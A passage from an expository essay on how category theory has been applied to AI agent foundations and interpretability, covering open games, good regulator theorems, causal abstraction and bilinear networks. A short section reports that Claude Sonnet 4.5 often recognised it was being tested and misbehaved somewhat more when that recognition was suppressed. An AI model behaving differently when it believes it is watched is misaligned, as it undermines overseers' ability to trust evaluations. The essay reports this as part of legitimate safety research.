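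The theory also leaves out much of what makes agents hard to define. In 2021 it didn't include probabilities, so it couldn't be used to state that an agent maximises expected utility. It requires someone to decide in advance where the agent ends and the environment begins, which is difficult for an AI system that runs on a computer it might be able to modify.

### Open games

Game theorists usually analyse a game as a whole. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, wanted to build large games from small ones. An open game receives an observation and sends out a move, while payoffs travel in the opposite direction. It has four parts:

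- a set of strategies
- a play function, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move
- a "coplay" function, which passes a payoff back to earlier players
- a best-response relation, which determines which strategies are best, given what has happened so far and a function k from possible moves to payoffs

Consider an investor who decides whether to make a loan. As a one-stage open game, this has no fixed solution, because k is still unknown. The investor simply picks the move with the higher value of k. Now add a second stage, in which the borrower either repays the loan or keeps the money:

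| | Investor's payoff | Borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 0 |
| Loan, repaid | 2 | 2 |
| Loan, kept | −1 | 3 |

The rule for composing the stages calculates the investor's k from the borrower's strategy. If the borrower plans to keep the money, lending is worth −1 to the investor and not lending is worth 0, so the investor doesn't lend. If the borrower plans to repay, lending is worth 2, but after receiving the loan the borrower does better by keeping the money. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the investor doesn't lend and the borrower would keep the money if the investor did.

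A modeller can replace the second stage without changing the first. If a court fines the borrower 2 for defaulting, keeping the money is worth only 1, and lending followed by repayment becomes an equilibrium. The old equilibrium also remains, because Nash equilibrium doesn't require players' plans to be optimal in situations that never arise.

Ghani and colleagues also proved that placing single decisions side by side with ⊗ and supplying the payoffs gives a game with exactly the usual Nash equilibria. They found it "somewhat surprising" that a compositional theory was possible, since the equilibria of a large game needn't come from equilibria of its parts. They solved this by recording how each part behaves in every possible context. CompMDP's designers likewise had to find out what to record about each part of a model.

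This reconstruction is elegant, but John Nash defined these equilibria in 1950, and game theorists already knew how to reason about later players' responses. In the simplest version, the prisoner's dilemma is equal to a game in which one player has four options, which is awkward for a theory of agents. Ghani and colleagues attribute this to a technical choice that a more elaborate version avoids. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that researchers later extended open games to Bayesian games, in which players may have private information. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) cites a Haskell library for open games.

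### Categorical cybernetics

A player in a game and a layer of a neural network both receive an input, produce an output and get feedback, and both have something to adjust, either a strategy or a set of weights. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) describe both with parametrised optics, a generalisation of lenses with an extra connection to whatever adjusts the strategy or weights. They also fixed a problem that open games had when one agent makes several decisions.

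Their main new finding concerns selection functions, rules for picking the best moves given the payoffs. Selection functions are the objects of a category whose arrows are optics, and the category's tensor product (⊗) describes Nash equilibria. The result is about category theory and depends on it. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) lists later applications of the framework, from Bayesian inference to server software.

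The point most relevant to agent foundations is a footnote by Capucci and colleagues, which says that agency belongs to a model of a system and not to the system itself. The same process can appear with or without an agent, depending on how the modeller draws the diagram. If so, their mathematics can describe an agent that someone has already identified, but it can't find one inside a trained network.

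### Polynomials for changing interfaces

Agents can gain tools and lose sensors, which changes what they can do and observe. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) describes such changes with polynomial functors. Each term in a polynomial represents an output the system can produce, and the term's exponent is the number of possible inputs the system can then receive. For example, suppose a program can send a login request, which a server accepts or rejects, or quit and get no answer. Its interface is y² + y⁰, or y² + 1.

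After a successful login the program can also send queries, so it needs a different polynomial. Spivak therefore attaches a new polynomial to each combination of output and input, which produces a tree. A game of chess has the same form, because each move and reply leads to a new set of legal moves. In another of his examples, a stem cell with three receptors may turn into a neuron with one, or it may die, after which its interface is 0.

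He proves that these trees form a monoidal closed category. "Closed" means that the ways of connecting one tree to another also form a tree, so a changing pattern of connections is a system that other systems can connect to. Spivak's earlier framework allowed the connections to change but kept the interfaces fixed.

The theorem needs category theory because it describes a category. But it covers every kind of interface, including a thermostat's as well as a chess player's, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Computer scientists have also had session types since the 1990s, which specify protocols whose permitted messages change during a conversation. Spivak acknowledges the close relationship.

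### Compositional active inference

Active inference is a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston and others. According to the theory, living things perceive and act to reduce a single quantity, free energy, which roughly measures how badly their observations fit their expectations. They can reduce it by changing their beliefs or by changing the world.

*Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2021) combines prediction and belief updating in a structure called a Bayesian lens. The forward part is a statistical model that predicts observations from their causes. The backward part uses Bayes' theorem to turn a prior belief and an observation into an updated belief about the cause. The main theorem is that one can reverse a model with several stages by reversing each stage and composing the results as lenses.

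Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days. The road is always wet when it rains and is also wet on a quarter of the other days, so it is wet on 40 per cent of days. A camera reports a wet road with probability 0.9 if the road is wet and 0.1 if it is dry. When the camera reports a wet road, one can work backwards:

1. The road is wet with probability (0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 6/7.
2. Half of all wet-road days are rainy, and no dry-road days are. The probability of rain is therefore 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

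Applying Bayes' theorem to the whole chain at once gives (0.2 × 0.9)/0.42, which is also 3/7. The backward step for the camera uses the 40 per cent from the forward step for the road, which is why the stages compose as lenses.

For simple cases like this one, Judea Pearl's belief propagation did the same job in the early 1980s. Smithe's theorem also covers continuous quantities, for which the reversed model may not exist or may not be unique. The theorem shows only that a chain of local circuits would work if each circuit's inference were exact. Smithe goes too far in saying that it explains why neuroscientists can describe much of the visual cortex as such a chain, with each circuit performing approximate inference. Only experiments can show whether the brain works this way.

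The 2021 paper leaves action and change over time for later work, and without them active inference is not yet a theory of agents. Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), adds the dynamics of neural circuits through functorial semantics, treating the inference problem as a diagram and the circuit that solves it as the diagram's meaning.

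### When a thermostat has beliefs

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in a 1970 paper that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. If this were true in a strong sense, any AI system that could control its surroundings would contain a model of them, which safety researchers might find and inspect. But Baez and John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, have pointed out that the proof covers only some good regulators.

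Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and others have worked on a better version for several years. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposed a test for when an observer may treat a system as having beliefs and a goal. The observer must be able to interpret the system's internal states as beliefs that are updated by Bayes' theorem, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs.

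*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) linked this idea to control theory. In control theory, a controller has an internal model of an outside system when a map from the system's states to the controller's states is consistent with how both change. Baltieri and colleagues used string diagrams to prove that, for systems without inputs, every controller with such a model can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner, with each controller state standing for a belief that the outside system is in one of the states that map to it. However, this reasoner ignores its observations. To apply the result to controllers, they also had to assume that the controller observes everything it regulates and stops reacting once it reaches its target.

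The same four researchers soon removed these assumptions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts with an agent, an environment and a set of acceptable joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the acceptable states include a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once inside. When the agent is in a given state, its "beliefs" are the environment states that R pairs with that state.

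Take a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 21 and on at 19. R then contains four joint states:

| Thermostat | Room temperatures in R |
|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 |
| Off | 20 or 21 |

In its "on" state, the thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. If the next reading is 20, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20, but the thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "19 or 20". The definition allows a belief to lose information in this way, but not to rule out anything consistent with both the earlier belief and the new reading.

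The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs of this kind that always imply its goal is met. The proof takes less than a page of elementary set theory. A categorical treatment of Bayesian statistics inspired the idea, and Virgo and colleagues suggest category theory for future work, but the proof doesn't use it. They describe their theorem as simpler and stronger than Baltieri and colleagues' result. As with CompMDP and its successor, category theory helped researchers find an idea that they could later use without it.

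The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective who rules out suspects one by one, but they do not yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is. The observer also chooses the boundary, the goal and R, so the same system can have many sets of beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead considers only a system's outward behaviour. For now, safety researchers who know only that an AI system regulates something well cannot tell whether its internal model is as trivial as the doorstop's.

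### Results without category theory

Garrabrant's best-known result predates Cartesian frames and uses no category theory. In 2016 he and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Each probability acts as the price of a bet that pays £1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues found an algorithm that uses a fixed-point theorem to set such prices.

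Many other properties follow from this one requirement. For example, if no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give a distant digit about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, long before it could calculate the digit. Like the categorical work, the algorithm is impractical, in its case because it is far too slow. But it solved a problem researchers had already recognised, which is that ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

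Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents addresses whether an AI system's concepts will match ours. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and two people each see a different batch of 500 flips. The coin's bias has two properties. Once we know it, one batch tells us nothing more about the other, and either batch alone is almost enough to reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if another agent makes the same predictions, we can recover the bias from any of its hidden variables that has the first property. The result still holds approximately when the two properties are only approximate, which matters for real data. The proofs use probability and information theory.

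In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved something closer to what Conant and Ashby had wanted, also without using category theory. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can extract a model of its environment from its choices. A doorstop doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem avoids the problem of trivial models.

We learn more about agents from these results than from most of the categorical ones, though researchers are starting to combine the two approaches. In the March 2026 forum thread *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (Moby-Dick, 2026), a participant, Jonty Male, reported that agent foundations researchers increasingly use tools from applied category theory, including in work on natural latents. Baez replied that most people working on both AI safety and category theory are part of Safeguarded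 AI.

### The MIRI and Topos summit

In May 2021 MIRI and the Topos Institute brought their fields together at an online summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions". Spivak, Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, organised it, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. It ran two mornings a week for three weeks. The organisers thought that safety research lacked good mathematical versions of ideas such as agency and control, and that category theory might supply them. They also wanted to look for collaborations.

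In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, the category theorist Joseph Hirsh reports that many conversations at the summit went the same way. A safety researcher would propose a problem, and a category theorist would question the concept behind it. For instance, when a safety researcher said that we want to control AI, a category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh mostly sympathised with the category theorists, but in most of these conversations didn't hear them then offer any tools. Hirsh suggested a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", where both groups would apply the ideas and see whether any were good enough.

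There seems to be no public record of a second summit. Several participants later worked on related problems. Dalrymple, who recorded an introductory conversation for the event, went on to design Safeguarded AI. Myers, who lectured on sheaves, now leads its project on double categorical systems theory. It is hard to know how much the summit contributed to this. In 2024, MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left.

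### The dispute over agent foundations

Critics inside AI safety complain that researchers have learned almost nothing about the AI systems people use from theories meant to apply to every agent. Large language models have been widely available since 2022, and the critics say that if the theories are useful, researchers should be able to determine whether a model updates its beliefs as logical induction requires, or whether its concepts are natural latents. Most attempts to apply the theories to these models have consisted of asking chatbots about decision problems, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

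The critics also say time is short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was once the leading advocate of agent foundations, has since said that powerful AI will arrive too soon for this research to have much effect. Defenders reply that nobody knows how much time is left, and that regulation could provide more. They add that the work needs little money or computing power, and that earlier theoretical work identified several problems that machine learning researchers now study.

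Their main argument is that nobody can run experiments on superintelligent AI before it exists, and results from current models may not apply to it, especially if AI systems invent new kinds of AI. A theory that covers all agents wouldn't have this problem. But the range of possible agents is enormous, and we may learn little about any one of them from a theorem that covers them all, as the doorstop shows. Current models give at least some evidence about the kinds of agents that companies are likely to build. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how closely future systems will resemble today's.

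Defenders also argue that the basic concepts are still confused and that mathematics has cleared up such confusion before. Hirsh's example is Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Mathematicians avoided it by giving up the assumption that every description defines a set and instead listing the permitted ways to build new sets from old ones. Hirsh hopes that researchers can treat truth, intelligence and control in the same way.

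The resolution of Russell's paradox is a real precedent, but it offers limited support. The paradox was an exact contradiction, so mathematicians could check that the new rules blocked the known argument for it. Confusion about agency is vaguer, and there is no comparable test for a new definition. Mathematicians also resolved the paradox decades before category theory existed.

Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation may be a better precedent. Turing published it before anyone had built an electronic computer, and it applies to every computer built since. Mathematicians trusted it partly because other definitions that looked quite different turned out to be equivalent. Agent foundations has no such agreement between definitions yet. The theorem by Baltieri and colleagues is a small step towards it, because it shows that control theory's notion of a model is a special case of the Bayesian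 one. Relating definitions in this way may be the most useful thing category theory can do for the field, since it is best at comparing different mathematical structures.

Theories of belief can also lead to experiments. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on sequences produced by simple random processes. They calculated how an ideal observer's beliefs about each process should change as it reads a sequence. These beliefs form a geometric pattern, and the researchers found the same pattern in the networks' internal activity. The prediction came from computational mechanics, a theory with roots in physics.

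Someone could test the work of Virgo and colleagues in a similar way by training a small network to regulate the temperature of a simulated room and calculating its "beliefs" from R. They could then break a sensor or change how the heating works, and see whether those beliefs predict the network's mistakes better than a simple statistical summary of its behaviour.

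## Results of category theory in interpretability

Interpretability researchers start with trained networks instead of definitions of agency, so they can test their theories more easily. They can read every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again. Category theorists have tried to define when a simple explanation of a network is correct, and have helped to design networks that are easier to explain. They have proved a useful bound on errors, but there seems to be no published case of a categorical result changing how researchers analysed a large trained model.

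### When a simple model explains a network

Researchers use causal abstraction to decide whether a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a network. Starting in 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University developed the version for neural networks, building on earlier work on general causal models. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. The summary is faithful if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

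Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Inside the network, two neurons have the values h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = a + 2b, and the output is (h₁ + h₂)/3 + c. The translation, τ, turns the two neurons into (h₁ + h₂)/3, which equals a + b. To test the proposal, run the network on 1, 2 and 4, but replace the two neurons' values with those from a run on 5, 3 and 1:

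| | Network | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run on 1, 2, 4 | h₁ = 4, h₂ = 5, output 7 | S = 3, output 7 |
| Values from the run on 5, 3, 1 | h₁ = 13, h₂ = 11 | S = 8 |
| Run on 1, 2, 4 with those values | 24/3 + 4 = 12 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The answers agree, as they would for any other numbers. A different network might compute b + c first and then add a. Its outputs would also always be right, so nobody could distinguish the two networks by their outputs. But the same replacement changes the second network's middle value to 3 + 1 = 4 and its output to 1 + 4 = 5, not 12, so the proposed explanation is wrong for that network.

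Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues didn't need category theory when they used this kind of test in 2023 on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. They found two yes-or-no values in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. One recorded whether the price was above the lower limit, and the other whether it was below the upper limit. Replacing one of them with its value from another prompt usually changed the answer as the simple model predicted.

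The test is weaker than it looks, because τ can do part of the computation itself. If the two neurons only copied a and b, and the next layer added all three numbers, the proposal would still pass with τ = a + b, although the neurons hadn't added anything. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if τ can be arbitrarily complicated.

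### Abstraction as a natural transformation

In the categorical version, the explanation is a string diagram with a wire for each variable and a box for each mechanism. One functor maps the diagram to the simple model, and another maps it to the network. A natural transformation between the functors consists of one map for each wire, and these maps must be consistent with every box. In the example, τ is the map for S, and the maps for c and the output change nothing. For the box that adds c, consistency means that running the network's step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the simple model's step. Geiger and colleagues already used this condition.

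Englberger and Dhami (*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, 2025) and Lorenz and Tull (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, 2026) arrived at this description independently. Both pairs use it to unify several earlier definitions. Englberger and Dhami also prove that their definition is equivalent to an ordinary one for standard probabilistic causal models, so in that setting they have restated the ordinary definition.

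The restatement does produce some new results. Judea Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observations. In 2023 Tara Anand and colleagues showed that results derived with these rules from a causal diagram simplified by merging variables also hold for the original diagram. Englberger and Dhami extend this to diagrams that also have variables deleted, as long as no deleted variable directly affects two or more others.

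Lorenz and Tull found a distinction between two kinds of abstraction that earlier definitions had missed. The usual kind requires only that the simple model and the detailed one agree about the results of interventions. The stricter kind also requires every mechanism in the simple model to correspond to a particular piece of the detailed one. They say that Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction and that, once corrected, it covers only the stricter kind. Nobody yet knows how often real examples meet the stricter condition, a question Lorenz and Tull leave for later. They also extend abstraction to quantum circuits, which could help explain quantum AI if that is ever needed.

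Englberger and Dhami also describe current interpretability methods in categorical terms. Many researchers think that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. Three concepts can share two neurons if each concept is a different direction in the plane, but then changing one neuron affects more than one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Englberger and Dhami's terms, it replaces a functor that preserves ⊗ only loosely with one that preserves it exactly. This describes the task, but they don't use it to train a better autoencoder.

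### How errors add up

Real explanations are only approximately right, and researchers often simplify a model in several stages. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that small errors at each stage don't guarantee a small error overall when error is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure.

In their example, two air conditioners with 100 settings each affect the temperature of a room, on a scale from 1 to 100. The first simplification ignores one air conditioner, and the second ignores the other as well. With both set to 100, the errors are:

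| Measure | First stage | Second stage | Sum | Actual error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Rischel and Weichwald's measure | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

In 39 per cent of cases the original model predicts a temperature above 1, compared with about 1 per cent for the final model. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01 per cent, but their formulas give 1.2 per cent.) Rischel and Weichwald show that with KL divergence, the overall error can be arbitrarily large even if the error at each stage is tiny. They prove that the overall error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each stage under their own measure, which is based on how easily an observer could tell which of two models produced a result.

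The proof uses the facts that the distance from one model to another is never more than the distance through a third, and that processing two sets of results in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. Category theory led Rischel and Weichwald to require that errors combine in this way, which someone thinking only about single abstractions could easily have missed. But the bound can be stated and proved without category theory. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves it for four measures of error, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) states a similar bound in ordinary probability theory.

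The bound would suit interpretability well. If researchers summarised neurons as features, features as circuits and circuits as an algorithm, with errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the total error would be at most 0.25. However, Rischel and Weichwald define the error as the worst case over all interventions. A model with only 100 yes-or-no variables has 3¹⁰⁰ interventions, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, because one can set each variable to yes, set it to no or leave it alone. Researchers therefore have to sample interventions, which the 2026 version of the bound allows only if the samples at different levels match.

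### Compositional interpretability

Causal abstraction requires someone to propose an explanation first. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether a model's own parts have meanings. All five researchers, including Bob Coecke, worked at Quantinuum.

"Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI" describes a model as a string diagram with a functor that assigns data to each wire and a computation to each box. An interpretation attaches human terms to the model. Abstract labels name the wires and boxes, and concrete labels name particular values. For example, a wire might be labelled "sprinkler", and its values 0 and 1 labelled "off" and "on". Labels for the diagram and for the computations must agree wherever both exist. If every wire and box has an abstract label, the model is compositionally interpretable.

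One of their example models predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, these determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. The model qualifies because all five wires and four boxes have obvious labels. Linear models, decision trees and causal models with labelled variables also qualify, as do the group's own language models, which developed from DisCoCat. Transformers and other standard neural networks do not qualify, because nobody can say in advance what most of their parts mean.

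A model that qualifies allows more kinds of explanation. If no path in the diagram leads from an input to an output, that input can't affect the output. In a typical neural network, paths lead from every input to every output, so the diagram can't rule out any effects. Tull and colleagues also propose proving a model's answer by rewriting its diagram. Suppose a model represents a yellow banana as sweet and answers "no" whenever someone asks whether a sweet thing is bitter. Replacing "yellow banana" with "sweet" in the diagram, and then replacing the question about a sweet thing with "no", proves that the model will say a yellow banana isn't bitter.

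This reasoning can fail for a black box. A loan model might describe employed homeowners as "reliable" and grant loans to applicants described as "reliable", but still refuse an employed homeowner, because the word "reliable" may play no part in how it handles that application.

Tull and colleagues illustrate these ideas with small worked examples instead of experiments, and acknowledge that no one has yet shown that the rewriting proofs are useful in practice. They also don't say what makes a term understandable to humans. For a large language model, their definition confirms that we can't yet interpret it but gives no method for finding the missing labels.

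In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest explanation from which someone could reconstruct what each part of a model does, within a chosen margin of error. Suppose a model recognises ten animals in ten colours. A diagram with a single box for all the combinations needs a table with 100 entries. Using separate boxes for animals and colours takes only 20 entries and a little more wiring, which makes the diagram shorter and easier to understand.

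Because shorter isn't always clearer, the 2026 paper includes a rule that redrawing the diagram improves the explanation if it shortens the description of the model by more than it lengthens the explanation of the parts. This follows directly from adding the two lengths together. The paper also contains a proof that compression always improves the explanation if the code for describing models gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to understand, but nobody knows how to write such a code for a large network. Co-author Kola Ayonrinde had already applied description length to sparse autoencoders in 2024 without category theory. The paper has no experiments and leaves practical tools to future work, with tensor networks as a promising candidate.

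### Networks that allow exact analysis

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, and a tensor network is a set of tensors joined along some of their axes. Dooms, Gauderis and others had already built small models of this kind. An ordinary network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to each, which makes it hard to see from the weights how the inputs combine. A bilinear layer instead multiplies two weighted sums, so each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a table of numbers describes exactly.

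For example, the product x₁x₂ has a table with ½ in two opposite corners and 0 in the others. A standard method in linear algebra, eigendecomposition, splits the table into patterns that don't interact:

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

With inputs of 3 and 5, this gives 64/4 − 4/4 = 15. In a real layer, researchers can examine the strongest patterns one at a time and discard the weak ones.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this to networks that recognise handwritten digits. The strongest patterns looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a few for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. They also worked on a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which a network labelled images by their similarity to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. An earlier team had needed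 the training data and a hint to find this rule. Pearce and colleagues read it directly from the weights, but they had to use a bilinear network because their method doesn't work on the original one. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked such layers into what they call a χ-net and trained it on photographs of house numbers. In a network with three hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide, they could remove about 70 per cent of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. They describe χ-nets as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks, but their figures show a gap of 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points:

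| Hidden layers | χ-net | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The computation their algorithm needs grows with the fourth power of layer width, so layers 32 times as wide would need about a million times as much. They also expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, because more layers interact.

Category theory plays a small role in this work. Pearce and colleagues use ordinary linear algebra. Dooms and colleagues draw their networks as string diagrams and use the diagrams in proofs. A theorem about copying quantum states also inspired the way they handle repeated inputs. But their algorithm adapts an existing method for compressing tensor networks, and physicists were drawing tensors as diagrams long before this work, a practice that *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) traces to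 Roger Penrose's work in 1971.

The main obstacle to using bilinear layers in larger models may be the need to train new models, rather than accuracy. Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers did as well as ordinary ones for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also describes bilinear transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks. But companies' existing models use other kinds of layers, and according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

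*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the language model unchanged and training a small bilinear network on its activations. The results suggest that much of the structure in these activations spans several dimensions, while standard dictionaries treat each concept as a single direction. The analysis relies on polynomial algebra, though the paper cites Gauderis and colleagues for its emphasis on how parts fit together.

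### Methods that work on large models

Other methods have gone much further with the models people use. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer. Researchers still can't reliably predict which features will change a model's behaviour when strengthened. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it will have such an effect.

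Some researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about nine in ten neurons in an open language model have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) reported that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold for other models, many of the labels that Tull and colleagues require may be easier to find than they expected. But researchers had to measure networks to discover this. Englberger and Dhami's categories can describe a network with or without superposition, but can't show which kind a given network is.

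The newest methods translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's Activation Oracles, from December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which turn Claude's activations into text. An autoencoder learns by trying to rebuild its input from a compressed version, so its training is close to the test Gauderis and colleagues propose, in which a good explanation lets someone reconstruct the part it explains. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although its researchers don't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

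Interpretability has also affected a safety assessment. In 2025 Anthropic's testers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that they were testing it, so its good behaviour might not have been typical. When researchers suppressed internal directions linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites this work as an influence.

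Category theory has no comparable case. The closest may be a 2024 paper by Jordan Taylor, which, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, uses Penrose's diagrams to analyse induction heads in trained transformers. Induction heads are parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, they make "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". But Anthropic's researchers had discovered induction heads in 2021 with ordinary matrix algebra and informal flowcharts, and Penrose's notation is older than its categorical version. Wu and colleagues' test of Alpaca shows that a formal definition can guide experiments on a fairly large model, but the definition they used didn't come from category theory.

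### Eighteen months

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would prioritize safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain fully how a model works, while translating activations into text was proving practical. Nanda's team had already made a similar change and now judges its methods by measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models.

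This moves both teams away from the purpose of the categorical frameworks. A complete interpretation, with a label for every part, formalizes the goal that Anthropic's team has put aside. The schedule is also a problem, because with the nine-year median lag of earlier successes, compositional interpretability would not get its first outside users until 2033, and it still has no general tool.

Some of the related work could fit into 18 months. Bilinear autoencoders work on existing models, so researchers can compare them with standard dictionaries now. Bilinear language models would take longer, because a company would first have to decide to train a large one. A team that simplifies a network in stages can already use Rischel and Weichwald's result, without learning category theory, to choose an error measure for which the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each stage.
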